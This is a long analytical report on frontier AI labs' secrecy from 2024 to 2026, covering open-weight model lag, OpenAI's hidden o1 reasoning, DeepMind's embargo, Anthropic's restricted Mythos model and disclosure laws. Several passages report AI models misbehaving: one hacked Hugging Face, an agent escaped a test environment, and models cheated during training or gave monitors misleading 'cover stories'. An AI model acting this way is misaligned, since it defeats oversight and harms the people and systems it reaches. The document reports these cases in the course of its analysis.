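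In 2025 the US Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a government licence. By July 2026, after Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model, officials were weighing milder steps than a ban on Chinese models, such as procurement limits and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

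Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) that the White House also decided in August to exempt American open-weight models from its plan for testing advanced AI. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the tests would apply only to closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities, and developers would submit those models voluntarily. Open models might face tests later if they became much more capable.

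As of mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over claims that it had distilled American models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two narrower proposals in Congress. One would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them, and the other would restrict the Defense Department's use of models from ten named developers. Neither had become law. American companies could therefore still download Chinese weights, and American labs that kept their own models closed still had to compete with those Chinese models.

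### How far behind open models are

Raschka measures the gap in time. For each open model, he takes the day its weights became public and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale:

lag = date of open weights − date of first closed model with an equal or higher score.

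Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1, 2026. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, so the lag was 64 days. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

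Part of Kimi's 64-day lag came from Moonshot's release schedule. The model was 52 days behind on October 23, when Willison tried it through its API (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Moonshot released the weights 12 days later.

Another method compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from the evaluation group METR. Mozilla estimated that open models reached a given task length 4.4 months after closed ones. Closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead meant they could complete tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models could. Open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months, and at those rates they would catch up in about 11 months. But the lag did not shrink steadily in Raschka's figures. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

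Other estimates of how far open-weight models lag vary with what researchers test. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in 2026 on its general index. In October, its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public tests and on tests whose questions are private. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* assesses the whole period more broadly.

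| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | General index | 3 months (best Chinese model), 6 months (best American model) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 9 public tests | 4–6 months |
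| *How far behind are open models?* | 8 private tests | 8–10 months |
| Interconnects | Overall judgement | 6–18 months |

The lag is longer on private tests, possibly because developers train on public questions or tune their models to them. A fixed set of tests can also fail to measure new kinds of progress. SemiAnalysis rated DeepSeek V3 almost level with OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, at 94.1 against 95.5 on a composite of four tests. By then OpenAI had moved on to reasoning models, and DeepSeek released one a month later.

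The gap between models also varies widely by task, which a single index doesn't show. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's Sol 88.8 on one test of agents working in a computer terminal. On professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means graders would prefer Claude Fable 5's work about 63 percent of the time.

The most important omission is unreleased models, and Raschka acknowledges that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic, for example, gave selected organisations a restricted model of the same class as Fable 5 about two months before it released Fable 5 to everyone. Counting from that earlier date would make Ergo's lag about eight months instead of six. If labs start using their best models internally for longer before release, the real gap could grow even if the public one stays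 the same.

A short lag supports what Zuckerberg and Liang said about models already on the market, but it is weaker evidence about a future hard takeoff. At the pace in Mozilla's data, a 93-day lead lets closed models handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as open models can. If abilities doubled every month, the same 93 days would make the leader about eight times as capable.

Even a model that trails by months can do harm. Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Defenders can use open models too. Reuters reported that after a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, the company relied on a Chinese open-weight model for its defence because closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

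### Do followers open their models whatever they believe?

Most developers that released their best weights were behind the leaders, which suggests that commercial interest explains the releases more simply than their beliefs do. A company with the third-best model cannot charge much for it. Giving it away can attract users and force the leaders to lower their prices, and the leaders learn little from a model weaker than their own. Björkegren cites two studies that found open-weight models cost customers 70 to 90 percent less to use than equally capable closed ones. On this account, Liang and Zuckerberg were explaining a policy that suited their companies whatever they believed.

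If a developer's decision to release weights depends only on whether it is behind its competitors, leaders will keep their weights private and followers will publish theirs. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek broadly fit this pattern. So does Mistral, which published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026 (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

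Anthropic is an exception to the pattern of trailing labs releasing their weights. In 2023 it was a newcomer trying to catch OpenAI, and it could have undercut ChatGPT by publishing Claude's weights. It never did, perhaps because it thought openness dangerous or because it expected to join a small group of winners. Meta is a second exception. AP's report on the August essay described Meta as struggling to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, yet it withheld Muse Spark at launch and Muse Wonder afterwards. Both companies hoped to catch the leaders and had reason to protect what they would be selling if they did. A lab's decision to release weights may therefore depend as much on the position it expects to reach as on its current one.

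Moonshot comes closest to being a leading developer that published its weights. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on its API, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all had 53. Willison noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Moonshot had promised to publish the weights within two weeks, and did. If it had been opening its models only because they were inferior, it would have had reason to reconsider.

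Moonshot had a practical motive, though. In July it had stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Krywko pointed out that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, so it can spread further than Moonshot's servers would allow. Moonshot can gain from this whether it is ahead of its competitors or behind them.

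Some companies also profit from other people's use of open models. Amazon, which published Ergo's weights on December 1, 2026, rents out computing power through its cloud business. Nvidia sells the chips and has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American startup that released its first open-weight model in October. Zhou argues that Nvidia gains when more developers build on open models, because they need more of its hardware. Amazon and Nvidia, like Bostrom's mining company, own something that becomes more valuable as an idea spreads.

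In these cases, commercial position is a better predictor of who releases weights than executives' statements about lasting leads. The cases are weaker evidence of what those executives believe. Since the launch of ChatGPT, no developer with a clear overall lead has published the weights of its best model, and neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot has yet had such a lead.

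## Publication embargoes and hidden methods, 2024–2026

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 described the kind of training method that OpenAI kept private. OpenAI was also hiding part of its reasoning model's output, and by spring 2025 Google DeepMind was delaying some of its researchers' papers.

### Hidden reasoning in o1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model. Before answering a question, o1 writes intermediate steps, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or a reasoning trace.

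OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports large gains from using reinforcement learning to train a model, o1, to reason before answering. With a single attempt at each problem on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent and GPT-4o solved 12 percent. o1 did better when OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning and when the model had more time to work on each question. Competitors could learn from the announcement that this kind of training was worth funding, but not which algorithm OpenAI had used, how large the model was or which problems it had been trained on.

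The traces themselves would have helped them, because a trace can serve as training data. To distil a reasoning model, a competitor sends it many thousands of problems, saves what it writes and trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the text. If a trace consists of tokens t₁ to tₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σ log p(tᵢ | problem, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the student gives to each token after reading the problem and the trace so far. Suppose the answer to a problem is 42. A student trained on the answer alone has one or two tokens to learn from and must work out for itself how to get there. A student trained on the trace may have thousands, including examples of how to spot an error and recover from it. It can then skip much of the expensive trial and error that taught the first model these habits.

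OpenAI decided to hide the model's raw reasoning traces and show users a summary of each one, written by the model itself. It explained that a developer might one day read the traces for signs that the model was manipulating a user, but that this works only if the model writes freely. OpenAI therefore did not want to train the model to keep its traces acceptable, and it did not want users to see traces without that training. It said it had also weighed user experience and "competitive advantage", and it acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

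OpenAI did not rank these reasons. The safety argument is a good reason to hide raw traces from ordinary users, but not from outside researchers, who could have read them under agreements like those OpenAI made for GPT-2 and helped with the monitoring. A wish to prevent distillation better explains why OpenAI would hide them from paying customers of every kind. OpenAI did print o1's traces for several difficult problems in the announcement, at little risk, since a handful of examples can't train a rival model. However, the post does not mention distillation, so this motive is an inference from the words "competitive advantage". OpenAI could also have wanted such protection without holding a winner-take-all belief, because a competitor that copied o1's habits could have sold a cheaper substitute within months.

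### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

In June 2024, three months before o1, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the labs' secrecy was far too weak. In *Lock down the labs*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, he called the methods then under development "the nation's most important national defense secrets."

Aschenbrenner wanted to protect both a model's weights and the "algorithmic secrets" behind it, but he thought the secrets were more urgent. Stolen GPT-4 weights would soon be out of date, whereas someone who learned a new training method could use it in every later model. He therefore thought labs needed to secure their methods years before their weights.

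Aschenbrenner roughly estimated that better algorithms were reducing the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.2, each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in algorithms is worth 10 times as much computing power, and a four-year lead 100 times as much. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, and he valued that secrecy at 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He thought US export controls on chips might raise Chinese labs' computing costs threefold, so about a year's worth of leaked algorithms would offset that increase.

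The calculation assumes that the rival discovers nothing on its own. If a Chinese lab finds improvements half as fast as the American labs do, a four-year head start is worth 10 times the computing power, not 100. DeepSeek's work on R1 suggests that such discoveries can come quickly. Aschenbrenner also believed labs would soon run out of internet text to train on, and anyone without the new methods would get stuck at this "data wall" however many chips they owned. If labs can find or buy more data, the methods are worth less than he supposed.

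He thought the leading labs had already stopped publishing their advances, so he said little against publishing and complained about leaks instead. Thousands of employees knew important secrets, and people talked about them at parties in San Francisco. He estimated that only dozens of people at a given lab needed the details of any one breakthrough, and he pointed out that trading firms keep secrets an employee could pass on in an hour's conversation. As AGI came closer, he wanted data centres with no connection to outside networks, secure rooms for all research staff, intensive vetting, and code that would run only with several people's approval. He thought labs could do this only with the government's help.

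One objection is that such tight security would slow American research. Aschenbrenner replied that a lab accepting a 10 percent slowdown alone might lose to its competitors, but that if every lab accepted it, the country would move at 90 percent of its former speed and keep a lead instead of giving it all away. Others thought the United States would stay slightly ahead even if everything leaked. He answered that a lead of one or two months would mean a reckless race, while a lead of one or two years would leave room to spend, say, an extra six months on safety research. For anyone who accepts this argument, wanting to win and wanting to be careful both favor tight security, so it is hard to tell from the policy which motive came first.

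Aschenbrenner cited the atomic bomb as a precedent. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite could be used to sustain a chain reaction. Early the next year Walther Bothe, working in Germany, measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work. Without Fermi's figures to check against, the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers the mistake that doomed it. The episode shows that withholding one paper can matter a great deal, but Fermi's silence was valuable only because Bothe had made an error.

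Two months later, Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, criticised the essay's assumptions about timing and set out obstacles to reaching AGI by 2027. The case for secrecy depends heavily on the date, though he did not attack secrecy itself. If AGI arrives in three years, a method leaked today may help produce it. If it takes twenty, most of today's methods will have spread or become obsolete by then, as Bostrom expected of early research, and keeping them secret would slow science for little gain.

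Aschenbrenner also predicted that a few American labs would pull far ahead of everyone else, including developers of open models, unless their secrets leaked. In December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one. Either the secrets leaked, which his prediction allowed for, or rivals made progress without them, or the labs' real lead is in models they have not released. The security effort he called for did not follow in the form he expected. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls took the place of a lockdown.

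### Safe Superintelligence

Also in June 2024, Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI the month before, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI describes itself as a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product". Sutskever said it would not build other products on the way to superintelligence, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* By mid-November 2026, 29 months after its founding, SSI had released no model, paper or public demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026).

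SSI has behaved more than any other lab as if it expects the winner to take everything. OpenAI and Google have products to protect, so ordinary business sense can explain much of their secrecy. SSI has no sales, and it gives up both current revenue and the reputation that papers bring to pursue a single prize. Its investors, who valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025, seem to accept that tradeoff. If they cared only about the prize and thought it was worth $1 trillion to SSI, that valuation would imply a 3.2 percent chance of winning it, ignoring the years of waiting. If they thought it was worth $10 trillion, the implied chance would be about 0.3 percent.

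SSI justifies its approach by saying that a company without product cycles can protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure and "scale in peace". It has not said that the first developer of superintelligence will keep a lasting lead. Its investors may also have hoped to profit even if SSI never built superintelligence. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in June 2025, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). A company that shows no work also avoids the risk that disappointing results will lower its valuation. In 2016 Sutskever defended publishing as a way to recruit, but that reason is weaker for a famous founder with billions of dollars and only about 50 employees.

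SSI may be relaxing its plan for a straight shot to superintelligence. In an interview in late 2025, Sutskever said that even a straight shot would involve releasing the superintelligence gradually. In July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia took a stake in SSI that the companies called "substantial". They did not disclose the sum (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*), but FutureSearch puts it at $5 billion. SSI said it would use the money to increase its computing power tenfold within a year because its research was now "worth scaling". In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, and that one of them expected a model within days. No model had appeared by November 25. FutureSearch gives a 40 percent chance that SSI will have shown the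 public nothing by the end of 2028.

### DeepMind's embargo

SSI could be secretive from its first day because it had no tradition of publishing. Google DeepMind had one, so it had to introduce secrecy through new procedures. On April 1, 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the lab had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's edge in AI.

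According to scientists cited in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), DeepMind had begun holding back some generative AI papers for six months if it considered them strategically sensitive. Researchers also needed several people's approval before they could publish. In 2023, Google had told its researchers to let product teams use their findings first, but had set no fixed delay. The new embargo depended on a paper's strategic value, whether or not a product was waiting for it.

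DeepMind's new reviews apparently protected Google's image as well as its techniques. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeats the scientists' account that the lab had withheld work in which Google's own models performed worse than others. Such results could drive away Google's customers but would hardly help a rival build a better model. DeepMind had also withheld research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Publishing it might have helped DeepMind compete, so the reviewers were perhaps trying to avoid a public quarrel.

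DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. This is compatible with the scientists' account, since a lab can publish a great deal while delaying the papers that matter most to competitors. The scientists spoke anonymously, and some had left DeepMind, which may have affected their view of the rules. But Demis Hassabis confirmed the general direction on the record in January 2026, when he told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that "there's so much commercial pressure" that labs could no longer share some things as openly. He called this a shame, but understandable.

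The length of the embargo supports his explanation, because six months is a long time in this market. At the pace Mozilla measured, the best closed models would handle tasks about 2.1 times as long after six months. DeepMind could build the idea into a new version of Gemini and sell it before others had read about it. A lab that expected a decisive strategic advantage within a few years would gain much less from such a rule, because its rivals would still learn the method while the race was going on. An embargo could still suit someone who believed in a decisive lead but thought the final stage was far off and planned to lengthen the delay later.

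Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the new rules ended an era of openness. She found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing another project as important as AlphaFold so readily. More than two million researchers have used AlphaFold2, for which Hassabis and John Jumper won a Nobel Prize. The reported embargo covered generative AI, where Google competes with OpenAI, so it would not apply to a scientific tool like AlphaFold. Her warning applies better to the additional approvals, if DeepMind requires them in every field.

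### Did the rules drive researchers away?

A lab that restricts publishing might expect to lose some of its researchers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, August 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where technical specialists work. Zeki used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, leaving out managers, executives and interns. DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Its share of hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26, the steepest fall Zeki found for a major AI lab in any region.

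| Company | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Share of people leaving DeepMind in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | | 21% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 14% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 25% |

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline had "coincided" with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers thought the rules might have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. But Zeki compared two distant quarters, which can't separate the embargo's effect from that of other changes in between. The comparison starts in 2023, when Google was also merging its two AI labs and turning them towards products.

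The leavers' destinations are more informative. Anthropic attracted more of DeepMind's leavers than any other company and had by far the highest ratio of hires to departures in the table, though it has generally kept its capabilities research private since at least 2023. Someone who left DeepMind mainly to publish freely would have been unlikely to choose Anthropic or OpenAI, yet 39 percent of the leavers joined one of them. Another 40 percent joined neither of these companies nor Meta, and freedom to publish may have mattered more to some of them.

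DeepMind's staff mostly gave Nolan other reasons for leaving. Three current and two former employees mentioned rivals' cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that were not yet public. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) adds a dispute over defence contracts and three missed deadlines for the Gemini 3.5 Pro model. One former engineer said people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and were "suddenly" asked to build products for Google. Tighter rules on papers were part of that change, but a researcher who resented being moved to Gemini might have left even with complete freedom to publish.

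DeepMind's share of European hiring can fall because Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic are recruiting more people there, even if DeepMind recruits as many as before. The company was still growing. To find the effect of the publication rules, one would have to check whether researchers whose papers DeepMind delayed left sooner than similar colleagues whose papers it let through. Zeki's data do not identify either group.

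Beliefs about the future of AI may have affected staffing more directly than the embargo did. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) attributes the fiercer competition for senior researchers partly to many developers' belief that AGI is near. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, left for OpenAI, and Jumper left for Anthropic two days later. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of his startup's team.

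### What closed labs may lose

People at leading labs told Albergotti that staff move between companies so quickly that the labs might as well publish their research. If so, withholding papers neither protects a lab's lead for long nor slows the field much. Hassabis, by contrast, listed the retreat from open research and shortages of memory chips among the things holding AI back, although he did not estimate how much difference the retreat made.

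Researchers who change jobs carry ideas between the few companies that can afford to hire them, but much less to universities and small firms, which then have less to build on and fewer results to offer in return. How much the large labs lose depends on where new ideas come from. Aschenbrenner thought that nearly all progress on the most advanced algorithms took place inside the labs and that academia had become "surprisingly irrelevant". If he was right, a lab loses little by not publishing. Hassabis remembered an earlier period when a few dozen researchers worked seriously on AI, knew one another and were mostly good friends. The transformer came out of that more open culture. If the next idea of similar importance also depends on people reading one another's work, it will take longer to arrive when all the labs have stopped publishing.

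Hassabis said a delay "may be a good thing" because society had a great deal to work out before AGI arrived. But he was describing a side effect of commercial pressure, whereas Anthropic had chosen secrecy partly to avoid speeding up the field.

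## Restricted models and new safety disclosures, 2026

DeepMind's embargo delayed papers, while Google kept selling access to its Gemini models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from nearly all its customers, but published a 244-page report on what the model could do. Through the rest of the year, labs continued to tell the public more about the risks and achievements of their best models, including some that outsiders could not use, but still said little about how they had trained them.

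### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model and Anthropic's most capable so far at coding. Anthropic said the model's hacking ability followed from its coding skill, because a model that can understand and change complex software can also find weaknesses in it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's makers. A criminal with the same model could have exploited such flaws before anyone repaired them.

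Anthropic therefore offered the model first to organisations that build or defend widely used software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that by June 2 the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, and that it was adding about 150 organisations.

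A week later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, said that safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. The public had waited about two months for this level of ability, compared with nine months for the full version of GPT-2. Unlike OpenAI, which released GPT-2's weights in 2019, Anthropic kept its model's weights private.

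Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real improvement in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic's most striking figures are counts of flaws found, with no comparison to how many a cheaper model would have found with the same effort. The improvement in exploitation that Epoch AI confirmed is still the best justification for restricting the model, because attackers need working exploits.

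### Why Anthropic might have held it back

The safety explanation fits the choice of partners, many of whom could repair the software they tested, and the general release, which came with safeguards. Anthropic also gave up some revenue. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so $100 million in credits would pay for up to 800 billion output tokens. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, but they used computing power it could have sold.

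Commercial interests would have favoured much the same plan. Competitors can't easily distil a model they can't reach through an ordinary account, and the partners were potential customers for an expensive product. A warning that a model is too dangerous to sell can also impress investors, and Anthropic went public later in the year. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted in April that Anthropic had announced no plans for a commercial release. By June the company was selling a model of the same class, so whatever its motive, it gave up those sales only briefly.

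Belief in a decisive lead explains the programme less well. Anthropic gave access to its best coding model to Google, one of its main competitors, and to Microsoft and Amazon, which were developing models of their own. All three also sold Claude through their cloud services, and using a model reveals much less than its weights or training methods would. Even so, a lab that thought the model might decide a contest for world power would have had good reason to keep it from them.

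### Models that may never leave the lab

By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing possibly permanent restrictions on their models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills of Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Staff discussed reserving future frontier models for internal deployment or selling narrower products with limited outside access, and some wanted to stop training more powerful models altogether. Neither company had announced any such plan, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026).

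The sources gave two technical reasons for their fear. During reinforcement learning, a capable model may learn to cheat or bypass safeguards if that raises its score. The most advanced models had begun to conceal their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. In 2024, OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning from customers partly so that developers could keep relying on it as a warning sign. That safety argument for hiding the reasoning is much weaker if models now mislead their monitors.

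Internal deployment keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, but it does not protect anyone from the model itself. The OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face had not been released. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The policy also gives the lab sole use of what may be the best available tool for AI research, so a lab seeking a decisive lead could adopt it as readily as one worried about the model's dangers.

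One way to tell them apart is to see whether a lab also limits its own use. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was postponing the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). OpenAI said that in September it had paused training and testing of its strongest models after one of its agents broke out of a restricted test environment. It described the pause as having "a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

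A fourteen-day delay is small, but six weeks is nearly half of the 93 days that separated the best open-weight model from the best public closed one in early December. A lab that cared only about finishing first would not volunteer for such a delay. A lab that believed a lead would be decisive might still accept one if it feared losing control of its own model more than losing to a rival. The companies reported these delays themselves, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much work either company gave up.

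Mills's sources spoke anonymously, and some feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Employees with that fear may be more likely than their colleagues to talk to a journalist, so their views may not be typical. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

### More results, fewer methods

Anthropic kept its first Claude in-house in 2022 and explained the decision a year later in a few sentences. Its report on Mythos Preview was the first it had published for a model it was not selling commercially. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had run to 98 pages, including the system card. Labs now publish more about what a model can do, how it might cause harm and how it behaved in tests. This information helps customers and regulators more than it helps a rival trying to build the next model.

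Mathematical results are an even clearer example of labs publishing an achievement without revealing how they built the model behind it. In 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing anything about the system that produced it. A lab can therefore contribute to science and show investors and recruits how good its private models are, while competitors learn only that such a model is possible. Ilya Sutskever defended a similar arrangement in January 2016, when he wrote that everyone should benefit from AI but that OpenAI need not share the science.

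Labs also began to publish figures on how much of their research AI was doing. OpenAI released estimates in November. Anthropic let the evaluation group METR make an independent estimate. METR's staff worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

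This estimate rested mainly on a combined benchmark score that had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may therefore have been speeding up more than its competitors, or its earlier scores may have been too low. The difference matters for beliefs about a decisive lead, because a lead can grow only if the leading lab speeds up more than the others.

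### What the law makes labs disclose

Some disclosure is now required by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows the California law. The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules in August 2026.

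| Rules | What developers must publish | What only officials receive | What developers may withhold from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A safety framework; a report on each new frontier model, with summaries of its catastrophic risks | Serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | Trade secrets, and details whose release would threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
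| New York | A similar framework and similar reports | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Much the same |
| European Union | A summary of the training data; for companies that signed a voluntary code, summaries of safety documents where these help to assess or reduce risks | On request, technical documentation that includes architecture, size and training compute; serious incidents | Trade secrets, and details that would weaken safeguards |

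None of these laws requires a lab to publish a model's parameter count or training method, both of which OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report. EU officials can demand much of that information but must keep it confidential. Training data is a partial exception, because a second California law also requires labs to publish a general summary of it. A method that gives one lab an advantage over another is almost by definition a trade secret, so the laws barely affect whether a lab shares it.

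A developer that redacts a document under the California law must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, so readers at least know that something is missing. It must also keep the full version for five years. But a developer does not have to publish a report on a model until it makes the model available to others. For a model in internal use, it only has to send a summary of the risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If labs keep their best models in-house, the law will guarantee the public less information about the models that most worry the labs' own staff.

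### Who decides what evaluators publish

Outside evaluators could fill this gap by examining what the public can't see. In September 2026 Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

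Another person with experience of such reviews told Reuters that the two sides were likely to disagree because the information a lab regards as crucial intellectual property is often what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, details of how a model was trained could help a competitor copy it, but could also help an evaluator judge whether it has learned to cheat.

Stan (2026), summarizing Reuters' findings in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict control until at least October 5. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could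 say when the cuts were large.

On October 15, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it was giving six evaluators from METR access similar to an employee's, including company equipment and internal tools. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. It could require redactions, however, and explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". In November OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, these organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

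METR's report on research at Anthropic was an early test of such terms. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose the removals and say whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

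That explanation doesn't mention customers or criminals. It fits a belief in a decisive lead, since a lab with that belief would be expected to withhold anything that would speed up a rival's next model, but it also fits other motives. Anthropic gave nearly the same reason for its secrecy in 2023, as a safety measure to avoid hastening AI progress, and an ordinary company with expensive research would want to hide the same facts. The redactions confirm that Anthropic considers its knowledge valuable to competitors, but they don't show why it wants to avoid helping them.

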